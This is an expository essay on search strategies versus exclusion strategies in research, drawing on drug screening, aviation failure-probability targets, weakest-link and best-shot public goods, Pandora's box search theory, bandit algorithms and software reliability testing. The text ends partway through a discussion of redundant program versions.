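# Searching for Rare Successes and Excluding Rare Failures in Research

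## What are the two strategies, and how do they differ?

In a *search strategy*, researchers try many candidates (designs, ideas, drugs, proofs) and succeed as soon as one works, however many others have failed. In an *exclusion strategy*, researchers have already chosen a design and must show that no situation, input or disturbance in a large, stated set makes it fail. The difference affects how funders choose projects, how engineers develop fusion power, and how much AI developers have to demonstrate about a model before they release it.

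A laboratory that screens chemical compounds for a drug is running a search. The chemists have a library of compounds and a check for the effect they want, say on a particular enzyme. They expect nearly every compound to do nothing, which doesn't trouble them much because a useless compound costs them only the price of testing it. A single compound that passes the check, and passes again when they repeat it, makes the whole screen worthwhile. That compound must then get through safety trials, so developing a drug eventually involves both strategies.

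Engineers who certify an airliner's flight controls, by contrast, have one design, and showing that it works on an ordinary day counts for little. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, gives guidance for this work in its circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The agency classes a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The engineers must show, among other things, that no single fault would cause such a failure and that the failure is "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the entire working life of all the aircraft of that type. Its average probability must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or lower.

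### What one result can settle

Write W(c) for "candidate c works" and F(x) for "the design fails under condition x". The chemists hope to establish that

∃c W(c), or in words: some candidate works.

The engineers hope to establish that

∀x ¬F(x), or in words: under no condition does the design fail.

The chemists need only one verified success to prove their statement, but to disprove it they would have to try every compound without success. One verified failure is enough to refute the engineers' statement, while proving it would require passing tests under every condition.

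The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on the engineers' half of this asymmetry. Scientific laws are universal statements, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he held experience can never verify a universal statement, while a single genuine counter-instance falsifies it. He used the chemists' half to object to the view that a statement is scientific if observation could verify it. By that standard "unicorns exist" is a scientific claim, even though nobody could ever show it to be false. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes, failing to see a unicorn in one place does not establish that there are none somewhere else.

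Popper also pointed out that a law can take the form of a denial. The conservation of energy amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine". An inventor who tries to build such a machine is searching the set of possible machines for one that works, and a physicist who asserts the law is claiming to exclude a working one from that same set. A single working machine would settle the question for both of them. Many failed attempts would not, although the physicist will have other reasons for confidence.

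This is why the two kinds of work can look similar from day to day. Engineers testing a control system go through conditions looking for one that breaks it, though they hope not to find one, much as the chemists go through compounds looking for one that works.

Successes and failures both need to be verified. Popper held that refutation is simple in logic but not in practice, because measurement error or a biased observer can produce a counter-instance that isn't real. He accepted that in practice one conflicting result is never enough. Contamination may make a compound pass the check, and a broken sensor on the test rig may make a control system seem to fail. Both teams ought to repeat the decisive result before they act on it, though the chemists will likely be tempted to believe their hit and the engineers to blame the sensor.

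### The same odds, read twice

Suppose that each of n independent trials has probability p of producing some event. Then

P(no event) = (1 − p)^n

P(at least one event) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an event has a 1% chance of occurring in each of 100 trials, the probability that it never occurs is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the probability that it occurs at least once is about 63%. The chemists therefore have a reasonable 63% chance of finding a drug in a library of 100 compounds, even though each compound has only a 1% chance of working. For the engineers, a design that handles each situation correctly 99% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 situations.

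The formula also shows that one unremarkable result carries little information, and that almost all the information is in the rare result, whether that is a success or a failure. When the first compound fails, the chance of finding one that works falls from 63.4% to 63.0%, whereas a success would have raised it to 100%. When the controls pass in the first situation, the chance of getting through all 100 without a failure rises from 36.6% to 37.0%, whereas a failure would have reduced it to zero.

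Both calculations treat the 1% as known, but it seldom is. Large numbers of unremarkable results can therefore also be informative. A long run of failures may lead the chemists to lower their estimate of the success rate, and a long run of passes may lead the engineers to lower their estimate of the failure rate.

The calculations also assume that the trials are independent, and dropping that assumption affects the two strategies differently. If the 100 compounds were such close variants of one molecule that they all worked or all failed together, the screen would amount to a single trial, and its chance of success would drop from 63% to 1%. For the engineers, the same perfect dependence would raise the chance of no failure from 37% to 99%. That shouldn't reassure them much, because a shared cause can defeat redundancy elsewhere in an aircraft. Designers protect a vital function with several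 redundant channels, and the FAA asks them to pay special attention to any single failure or event that could damage more than one channel at once.

The strategies also differ in who controls n. The chemists can buy more compounds and stop at the first good one. If each compound has a 1% chance of success, 300 compounds give them a 95% chance of at least one success. The engineers can't choose how many hours airlines will fly or what weather the crews will meet, and a popular design will face more situations. With a 1% chance of failure in each of 300 situations, the design has only a 5% chance of surviving them all. To raise that to 95%, the engineers would have to cut the failure rate to roughly 1 in 6,000, and a lower rate takes more tests to demonstrate.

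Aviation's figure of one in a billion comes from this kind of calculation. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the objective is less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. When p is very small, the chance of at least one event is close to n times p. So if a typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each condition is allowed a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion per flight hour. The 100 is plainly a round number, and the target for each condition depends on it.

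### Best shots and weakest links

In economics the contrast comes up as a question about how separate efforts combine. A public good is something that benefits a whole community whether or not each member has paid for it, and economists had traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of what everybody contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules matter in practice. If each person looks after one link of a chain, the chain is as strong as its weakest link. If there is a single prize of overwhelming importance and anybody's effort might secure it, the community gets whatever the best effort achieves. With x1 to xn for the individual contributions and X for the amount that the community ends up with, the rules are

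summation: X = x1 + x2 + … + xn

weakest link: X = min(x1, x2, …, xn)

best shot: X = max(x1, x2, …, xn).

A search is a best-shot problem, since the result depends on the best of many efforts, while an exclusion is a weakest-link problem, since the result depends on the worst of many parts. The essay *a model of strong link science and peer review* gives a popular version of this distinction, using the terms "strong-link" and "weak-link" from the writer Adam Mastroianni. For example, a javelin competition records only the longest throw, but a team can't win an obstacle course until its weakest member finishes.

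The maximum and minimum rules lead to opposite decisions about what to work on next. Under the maximum, improving a poor candidate helps only if it overtakes the leader, so the chemists should drop poor compounds quickly. The engineers should find the condition that the design handles least well and work on that, because under the minimum, improving anything else doesn't change the result.

They also change what people do when they act separately. Hirshleifer showed that people's usual tendency to contribute too little to public goods gets worse under the best-shot rule and much milder under the weakest-link rule. Under the best-shot rule, a person can leave the work to others, since one of them may succeed for everyone, whereas a person who neglects his part under the weakest-link rule lowers the result for himself too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest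 Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction on people who contributed in sequence, and their results strongly confirmed it.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Hal Varian, also an economist, applies the model to the reliability of computer systems. He illustrates the rules with a city's defences. A single wall of uneven height protects the city only as well as its lowest point does. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, a low wall does no harm. He then shows that as more people join a project, the system becomes more reliable if their efforts add up, but less reliable if it depends on the weakest link. The weakest link is the least motivated or least able contributor, and a larger group is likely to include a worse one.

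Hirshleifer's results about motives apply to research teams but not to the candidates themselves, because his contributors decide how much to give and nobody decides how potent a compound will be. His arithmetic still applies to the candidates. Varian notes in passing that if one thinks of the contributors as draws from a distribution, the quantities that matter are the highest and lowest draws.

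Most real problems lie between the extremes. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his earlier paper under the same title, gives a formula for part of the range:

X = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn,

where the contributions now run in order from smallest to largest and each w is a weight. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If w1 is 1 and the rest are 0, it is the weakest-link rule. Weights that fall off gradually describe a problem in which the worst part matters most and the second worst still matters somewhat. (One could reach the best-shot rule in the same way, by putting the only weight on the largest contribution.) Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, use the names "weaker-link" and "better-shot" for softened versions of this sort, and find them common in cooperation between countries. A drug screen is arguably better-shot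 too, since a second good compound is worth having in case the first one disappoints.

Systems can also nest one rule inside the other. An aircraft function with three redundant channels follows the best-shot rule, because one working channel is enough. The aircraft as a whole follows the weakest-link rule, because it needs all of its flight-critical functions to stay in the air.

### Why spread helps a search and hurts an exclusion

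Searching for rare successes depends on the best candidate drawn, and excluding rare failures depends on the worst, so the average can be a poor guide to either. Suppose two sources supply candidates, and each candidate gets a quality score. Scores from the narrow source follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 5. Scores from the wide source have mean 40 and standard deviation 15, so the narrow source is 10 points better on average.

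For n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score is μ + kσ and the expected worst is μ − kσ, where k depends only on n. For 100 draws, k is about 2.51, so the expected best score is about 62.5 (50 + 2.51 × 5) from the narrow source and 77.6 (40 + 2.51 × 15) from the wide one. The expected worst is about 37.5 from the narrow source and 2.4 from the wide one.

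| Draws | Best, narrow source | Best, wide source | Worst, narrow source | Worst, wide source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 63.1 | 42.3 | 16.9 |
| 100 | 62.5 | 77.6 | 37.5 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 88.6 | 33.8 | −8.6 |

A funder who wants one outstanding result and can pay for 100 attempts should choose the wide source, despite its lower average. A manufacturer who must install all 100 parts in a machine that stops if any of them breaks should choose the narrow source. The narrow source has the higher expected best score for up to three draws, but the wide source leads from four draws onwards, by a growing margin.

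The wide source has a lower expected worst score mainly because its scores vary more, and only in small part because its average is lower. If its mean were raised from 40 to 60, it would beat the narrow source by 10 points on average, but its expected worst score in 100 draws would still be only about 22, compared with 37.5 for the narrow source.

The funder gains from spread only if she can recognise the best candidate, since with an unreliable check she will sometimes pick one that scored well by luck. These figures also depend on scores following the bell curve far out at its ends, where data are scarcest. Real scores may well have longer tails, at the top or at the bottom, and then the gap between the two sources could be quite different.

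### "Rare" and "none" are matters of degree

The engineers' claim that no condition makes the design fail is an approximation, because "extremely improbable" still allows a small probability. The FAA permits higher probabilities for less severe failures. A hazardous failure, which may seriously injure or kill a small number of people other than the flight crew, can have a probability on the order of 1 in 10 million per flight hour. For a major failure, which may cause passengers physical distress and possibly injuries, the figure is 1 in 100,000. The FAA also generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable, because the analysis itself is too uncertain.

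An exclusion also covers only a stated set of conditions. If the set is small enough, engineers can test everything in it. The newsletter article *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* takes its title from a famous remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra and points out that he knew it was an exaggeration. Testing every possible input to a function proves it correct, and testing a function that handles dates on every date within 10,000 years of today shows that it works for those dates.

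A finite set can still be too large to check case by case. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion. Each took only tens of microseconds, but he estimated that trying them all would take more than 10,000 years (quoted in Scenario Plus' *Classic Book Review*). The alternative is to reason from the structure of the circuit or program, which covers many cases at once. His essay later works through a proof that a program is correct.

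Aircraft engineers face a harder version of this problem, because they may be unable even to list all the states a complex system could get into. The FAA therefore accepts evidence from the development process that they wrote down all the requirements, checked that these were complete, and verified that the design meets them. It also limits the conditions they must consider. For example, they must consider turbulence, lightning and precipitation only up to the severity established by certification standards and precedent. They also assume that the manufacturer builds the aircraft to the approved design and that the airline operates and maintains it by the approved procedures. Their evidence therefore doesn't cover more severe weather or improvised maintenance.

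Sometimes nobody can specify the set. A cabin may be evacuated for so many reasons that the FAA has not been able to define scenarios in which a manufacturer could demonstrate that some emergency equipment is reliable. The FAA exempts that equipment from the probability requirement and asks instead for particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations.

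## How should a search for a rare success be run?

Anyone who runs a search has to decide which candidate to try first, how many to try at once, when to give up, and how far to trust a candidate that seems to work. The chemists with their drug library can almost ignore order, because the compounds look much alike before testing. A research director usually can't, because her projects differ in cost, odds of success and value if they succeed.

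### Which candidate to try first

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a simple version of this problem. Pandora faces a row of closed boxes, each holding a prize of unknown size. She knows the odds for every box and pays a fee for each one she opens. She can stop whenever she likes, and she keeps only the best prize she has found. For a research director, each box is a project, and the fee is the cost of finding out whether it works. The director will use only one of the results, as when two new methods would make the same product.

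Weitzman's solution gives each box a number, its reservation price or reservation value. This is the size of prize, already in hand, that would leave Pandora indifferent between opening the box and stopping. Suppose she already holds a prize z. Opening a box helps her only if its prize X is larger than z, and then she gains the excess, X − z. She is indifferent when the fee c equals the excess she can expect:

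c = E[max(X − z, 0)].

If the box holds a prize V with probability p and is otherwise empty, the expected excess is p(V − z). Setting this equal to c gives

z = V − c/p.

The term c/p is the average amount Pandora would spend to get one success from boxes of this kind. Weitzman proved that she should always open the box with the highest reservation value and stop once her best prize exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

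Suppose the director has two projects:

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 2% |
| Cost | 10 | 10 |
| Expected net value | 40 | 10 |
| Reservation value | 80 | 500 |

If she could afford only one project, she should choose A. If she can try both in turn, she should start with B. She stops if B works, and otherwise goes on to A, which is worth 40 to her. The total is

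−10 + 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 40 = 49.2.

If she starts with A, she will want to try B whatever happens, because even a prize of 100 is below B's reservation value. She therefore always pays for both, and the total is

−20 + 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 0.5 × 100 = 49.0.

She ends up with the same prize in either order. The difference of 0.2 arises because trying B first saves her A's cost of 10 in the 2% of cases where B succeeds.

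That is a small gain, and trying both projects matters much more than trying them in the right order. The gain is also small in Weitzman's own example, which compares two manufacturing processes. Alpha would save either 100 or 55 with equal probability, while omega had a 20% chance of saving 240 and would otherwise save nothing. Alpha was cheaper and quicker to develop, but starting with omega was worth slightly more, 56.3 compared with 55.9. The order matters more when an early success would make a lot of expensive work unnecessary.

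Only prizes above the reservation value z enter the calculation, so a project's place in the queue doesn't depend on how badly it usually turns out. More spread among the top prizes raises z, which is another way that spread helps a search. But a long shot comes early because its prize is large. If every project offered the same prize, the one with the highest chance of success per dollar would come first.

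Weitzman mentions in a footnote that his equations can also cover a project that might cause a catastrophic accident, wiping out the rewards and ending the search. Suppose each attempt at A or B carries a 1% risk of such an accident. A's reservation value falls only from 80 to 78, while B's falls from 500 to 329. A director who kept trying projects like B until one worked would have about a one in three chance of an accident first. The director should still try B before A at a 1% risk, but should try A first at a 12% risk.

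The rule depends heavily on its assumptions, as Weitzman warned. It assumes that Pandora knows the odds, opens one box at a time, and learns nothing about one box from another. Theorists have since relaxed some of these conditions, and *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) surveys the results. In a version by Kleinberg and colleagues, the searcher inspects each project in stages and can drop it after any stage. A project's reservation value changes as she learns more about it, and she always works on the project whose reservation value is currently highest.

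Kleinberg and colleagues also found a shortcut for calculating the value of the best search in Weitzman's original problem. That value equals the expected maximum of the prizes, ignoring costs, when each prize is capped at its project's reservation value. For A and B the capped prizes are 80 and 500, so the expected maximum is 0.02 × 500 + 0.98 × 0.5 × 80, or 49.2 again.

### How many to run at once

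Trying one candidate at a time saves money, because an early success makes the rest unnecessary, but it can take a long time. When American officials set out to produce material for an atomic bomb, they backed five methods at once. Scherer (2011) recounts in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that in May 1942 they expected each method to cost about $100 million. Their ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 they considered centrifuges one of the best prospects, but the method proved intractable, and they cancelled its production plant less than a year later. If they had backed only centrifuges, they would have had to start again in the middle of the war.

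In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the RAND Corporation's work on US Air Force research policy, Nelson (1959) modelled when this kind of duplication is worth the cost. The case for duplication is clearest when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

Scherer reports an example from Nelson's 1961 paper on the same subject. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The tests have a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance of revealing a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes at once, then finishes a good design if it has one and a poor one if it doesn't. The last column adds Nelson's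 price for delay, $1 million a month.

| Prototypes at once | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 64% | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 78% | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 87% | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 92% | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

The second prototype is worth building even if delay costs nothing. It adds $10 million but saves an expected $12 million, because it cuts the chance of having to finish a poor design by 24 percentage points, and a poor design costs $50 million more to finish. The third prototype saves only $7.2 million this way, which is less than it costs, so the Air Force should build it only because time is valuable.

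Scherer objected that Nelson had left out the option of building prototypes one after another. If the Air Force builds up to three prototypes one at a time, moving to the next only if the current design is poor, the expected cost is $80.4 million. That is less than the expected cost of any of the parallel plans, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Building three at once costs $10.4 million more and finishes about 19 months sooner, so it is better if each month saved is worth more than about $540,000.

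A mixture often does better than either extreme. Scherer calculated the most profitable plans for a search in which each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of a success that brings in $25,000 a year until year 25.

| Rounds | Trials planned in total | Chance of success | Expected time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 66% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 174 | 83% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 222 | 89% | 1.70 |
| 4 | 264 | 93% | 1.92 |

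The searcher can afford to plan more trials when she runs them in successive rounds, because she pays for the later ones only if the earlier ones fail. In calculations with rounds of equal size, moving from one round to two raised profit substantially, while a third and a fourth added little. Scherer had found in earlier work that starting small and expanding is cheaper. For projects with a 5% chance of success each and a target of a 95% chance of at least one success, the best schedule over six rounds was 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 projects.

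He also found that learning affects the choice. The searcher has more reason to run projects one at a time if each result improves the next project's prospects, and more reason to run them together if teams working at the same time can help each other.

### Finding the source with the best extremes

So far the searcher has known the odds, but often she has to learn them as results come in. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler chooses among several machines with unknown payouts, and on each turn she sees only what the chosen machine pays. She usually wants the largest total, so she looks for the machine with the highest average payout, whereas in a search only the largest single payout counts.

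Cicirello and Smith (2005), in *The Max K-Armed Bandit*, proposed this version for choosing among rules of thumb for solving scheduling problems. They showed that, under certain assumptions, the searcher should increase the trials she gives the best-looking option at a double exponential rate relative to the others, so that it soon gets nearly all of them. This rate worked better than faster or slower ones on two kinds of scheduling problem.

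Carpentier and Valko (2014), in *Extreme bandits*, studied sources with heavy tails, where very large results are rare but not vanishingly so. They assumed that the chance of a result above x is close to Cx^−α when x is large. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Provided α is above 1, the expected best of n draws is then roughly

(Cn)^(1/α) × Γ(1 − 1/α),

where Γ is the gamma function and the last factor is a constant for any given α.

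Suppose two sources follow the formula exactly. The steady one has α = 4 and a minimum result of 10, and the erratic one has α = 2 and a minimum of 4. The steady source has the higher average, 13.3 against 8, but over 1,000 draws its expected best result is about 69, compared with about 224 for the erratic source. A method that maximizes the average would therefore select the steady source, which is the wrong one for finding a rare success.

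ExtremeHunter, an algorithm by Carpentier and Valko, draws from every source a minimum number of times and estimates the tail of each source's distribution. It then makes an optimistic estimate of the best result each source could produce over the whole budget, and draws from the source with the highest estimate. Carpentier and Valko proved that with a large enough budget the algorithm does almost as well as someone who knew the best source from the start. However, the user has to supply a bound on how quickly each source's results settle into the assumed pattern, and no method can reliably learn that bound from the data.

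Heavy-tailed payoffs can also mislead the researchers who study them. In a simulation of research with very uneven payoffs, Scherer threw darts at random at a board of 100 prizes and counted each prize only once. The average prize was $7,032. If each throw cost $6,000, 50 throws should lose about $22,000 on average, because they would hit only about 39 or 40 different prizes. Scherer's 40 runs instead showed an average profit of nearly $150,000. He acknowledged that luck had made his results erratic. His conclusion that cheaper trials justify running more of them is sound, but 40 runs were too few to show the best number of trials.

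Some searches have no heavy tail at all. Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025), in *Put CASH on Bandits*, studied the choice among types of machine-learning model, each of which has settings to tune. A model's accuracy can't exceed 100%, and most results bunch just below the best that each type can reach. Their method, MaxUCB, ranks each type by

best result so far + (a × log t / n)²,

where n is the number of trials of that type, t is the number of trials overall, and a controls how much the method explores. The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, because when results bunch near the ceiling a few trials are enough to show roughly where the ceiling is. On four standard benchmarks MaxUCB beat earlier methods, including ones designed for heavy tails. A higher average still didn't guarantee a higher maximum, so the searcher had to aim at the best result here as well.

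### When to give up

In Weitzman's model, Pandora knows the odds for each box, and the boxes are independent, so after 100 failures the next box is exactly as attractive as it was at the start. She stops only when she holds a good enough prize or has no worthwhile boxes left. Real researchers, however, usually have to ask whether a run of failures means that nothing will work.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an approach is sound. If it is, each trial has a 10% chance of success, and if it isn't, no trial can succeed. After k failures, the chance that it is sound is

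0.9^k / (0.9^k + 1).

Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and that a sound approach succeeds in 10% of trials while an unsound one never succeeds. The chance that the approach is sound falls to 26% after 10 failures and 11% after 20. If a success is worth 1,000 and a trial costs 10, another trial is worth running as long as that chance is above 10%. After 21 failures it is below 10%, and the researcher should stop.

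The calculation is different when a researcher is working through a list of candidates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that exactly one of 100 candidates works and a 50% chance that none does.

| Failures so far | Chance that a working candidate exists | Chance that the next one works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50% |
| 50 | 33% | 0.67% |
| 90 | 9.1% | 0.91% |
| 99 | 0.99% | 0.99% |

Each failure makes the searcher less confident that the search will succeed but more confident in each remaining candidate, because the failure eliminates one of its rivals. If every candidate costs the same to test and the first was worth testing, then every remaining candidate is also worth testing, including the last.

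Benkert and Letina (2025), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, turn this into a striking result. In their model at most one project in a continuous range can succeed, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. If p is the initial chance that a success exists and u is the share of projects still unexamined, the chance after failure is

up / (up + 1 − p).

Benkert and Letina consider a researcher who examines the cheapest projects first, with the cost of the remaining ones rising without limit. They prove that if such a search is worth starting, it is never worth stopping before it succeeds.

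The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that the researcher plans to stop. In her last round she would add projects until the next one was worth no more than its cost. If that round fails, the remaining projects become more likely to succeed, so the next one is worth more than it costs and she should continue, which contradicts her plan. She also never finishes the list, because the last projects are too expensive. With probability 1 − p there is nothing to find, and she searches forever.

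The researcher puts less effort into each successive round. Suppose p is 50%, a success is worth 100, and the cost rate is 10/(1 − j), where j is the share of projects already examined. A researcher who looked only one round ahead would examine 80% of the projects in the first round, 8% in the second, 0.8% in the third, and so on, and would never examine more than 89% in total.

Benkert and Letina conclude that outsiders should be cautious about telling researchers to give up, since what looks like stubbornness may be a rational response to failure. But this result holds only if researchers can keep reducing their effort without limit. A laboratory that has to pay rent and a minimum staff can't operate at a thousandth of its normal size, and these ongoing fixed costs would eventually make stopping the better choice.

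A manager therefore needs to know whether a failure counts against the whole approach or only against one candidate. Often it counts against both. Benkert and Letina give the example of malaria, whose spread Ronald Ross traced to mosquitoes in 1897. If researchers looked for the parasite in soil and didn't find it, water or insects became more likely sources, but it also became more likely that their methods couldn't detect the parasite anywhere.

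When one project's result changes the odds for others, the director can recalculate their reservation values before choosing again. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that a rule of this type remains optimal for many ways of learning. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) gives a procedure for boxes whose contents are related. But no simple rule is optimal in every case. Beyhaghi and Cai report that with arbitrary correlations, a searcher who has to learn the odds from past samples may need exponentially more samples as the number of boxes grows, even to come close to the best search.

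### Information and payoff

A long shot usually fails, as everyone expected, and so it usually teaches little. Information theory measures how much an experiment with two outcomes can be expected to teach, in bits:

H = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p)).

An experiment with even odds yields 1 bit, the maximum. One with a 1% chance of success yields about 0.08 bits.

Some people conclude that researchers should prefer experiments with even odds. The blog post *The 50% Rule* (2025) argues for this with a needle hidden among a billion pieces of straw and a metal detector that can scan a pile of any size. If the searcher halves the pile each time, she finds the needle in about 30 scans. The post calculates that a cautious searcher who sets aside only 10% each time would need 104. (That is probably too high. Each of her scans yields 0.47 bits and she needs about 30 bits, which suggests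 roughly 64 scans, but halving is still much faster.)

An experiment with even odds of success yields the most information, so choosing such experiments is good advice when a success certainly exists and one test can cover half the candidates. Chemists who can test only one compound at a time have no such experiment. The amount of information also doesn't reflect what a success is worth. Suppose two experiments each cost 10. One has even odds of a prize of 100, so its expected net value is 40. The other has a 1% chance of a prize of 10,000, so its expected net value is 90, although it yields less than a tenth as much information.

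Donald Reinertsen, who writes about product development, says, "High probability of failure does not equal bad economics". The blog post *high probability of failure* (2023) repeats his example of a newsboy who makes 50 cents on each paper he sells and loses 25 cents on each one he doesn't. He should keep adding to his stock until the chance of selling the last paper falls to one in three. At that point he breaks even on the last paper on average, even though it goes unsold two times out of three.

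Information is valuable when it changes what the researcher does next. A cheap pilot study may be worth running if its result decides whether she spends $10 million on a full trial. The pilot's value then depends on how much money a wrong decision would waste, and the number of bits of information it provides doesn't measure that.

### What an imperfect check does

All of this assumes that a researcher can recognise a success when she has one. When successes are rare, even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false ones. Suppose that 1 compound in 1,000 works, and that the check passes every compound that works but also passes 1% of those that don't. In a library of 100,000 compounds, 100 work and pass, and 999 of the 99,900 useless ones also pass. Only 100 of the 1,099 that pass are real, or about 9%. In general,

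share of passes that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of candidates that work, s is the chance that a working candidate passes, and f is the chance that a useless one does. If 1 compound in 10 worked, the same check would be right about 92% of the time it passed one. A chemist who is used to the easier search may therefore trust her check far too much in the harder one.

The false passes add to the cost of the search. Suppose testing a compound costs $1 and following up a pass costs $1,000. To find one real drug, the chemists test 1,000 compounds on average, for $1,000, and follow up about 11 passes, for $11,000. In Weitzman's formula, c/p is then about $12,000, so the search is worth starting only if the prize is larger. Cutting the false-pass rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower the total to about $3,000, while making the initial test free would save only $1,000.

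If a second check had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would raise the share of real successes from 9% to 91%. Repeating the same test may achieve much less, because a compound that interferes with the test's signal will do so again. The chemists therefore need a check that would go wrong for different reasons.

Errors have a similar effect when the check gives a score. Candidates from the wide source described earlier had a mean quality of 40 and a standard deviation of 15. With a perfect check, the best of 100 has an expected quality of about 78. If the check adds a random error that also has a standard deviation of 15, the top candidate will score about 93 on average, but its expected quality is only about 67. Testing more candidates makes this overestimate larger, so researchers who have tested many can expect the winner to score lower when they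 test it again.

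## What does it take to exclude a rare failure?

Engineers who want to exclude a failure usually begin by running the system and watching for one. A long run without a failure is good evidence that failures are uncommon, but rarer failures require longer runs. For the rarest failures, engineers also have to reason about how the system works, so their conclusion is only as reliable as their understanding of it.

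### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes n independent trials, and let p be its unknown chance of failing in any one of them. The chance of a clean run is again (1 − p)^n. The engineers want to know how large p could be before a clean run would have been surprising. If they treat anything with less than a 5% chance as surprising, they solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

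p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, engineers who see no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/300, or 1%. The probability that this particular system fails below that rate may not be 95%, because it also depends on how reliable such systems usually are.

The trials can be flights, hours of operation or prompts given to an AI model. The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use, that nobody changes the system in the meantime, and that the testers notice every failure.

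Aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours therefore requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one unit. A thousand units running day and night would take 340 years. If one failure occurred, the bound would rise from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the engineers would need 4.7 billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defended this seemingly excessive target in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of failing at least once, and each aircraft carries many such systems. But they were concerned that nobody could show that complex software met the target.

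### Why shortcuts don't rescue the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA examined the main ways of shortening the test. They used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a 10-hour flight, and calculated the expected wait for the first failure of a system that just met it. The wait was 1.14 million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000 units. They added that these systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than 10 at once.

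One possible shortcut is a reliability growth model, which uses a program's past failures, as engineers find and repair its bugs, to extrapolate the failure rate of the repaired program. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program whose chance of failing on each input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. To meet their target at 10 inputs a second, the program could fail on no more than about 3 inputs in a quadrillion. The model predicted that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.) Across the six programs they considered, the predicted time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

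Progress slows because testers tend to meet the frequent bugs first. In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of the testing of a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new bug, so engineers then need another long run without failures to rule that out.

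Testing faster than real time helps with slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's target needs only 1.3 years of testing. But flight controls handle at least 10 inputs a second, so tests at that speed take as long as the flights would.

Computers have become much faster since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that engineers could now simulate far more operating time. They pointed out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

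Another shortcut borrows the idea of redundant channels. Three teams write separate versions of the program, and the system goes with the majority. If each version fails on a given input with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p².

If p is one in a million, that is 3 in a trillion per input, or about 1 in 100 million per hour at one input a second. Engineers could measure each version's failure rate with a feasible amount of testing and use those rates to calculate the system's. But this calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli showed that without independence, the same three versions could have a failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

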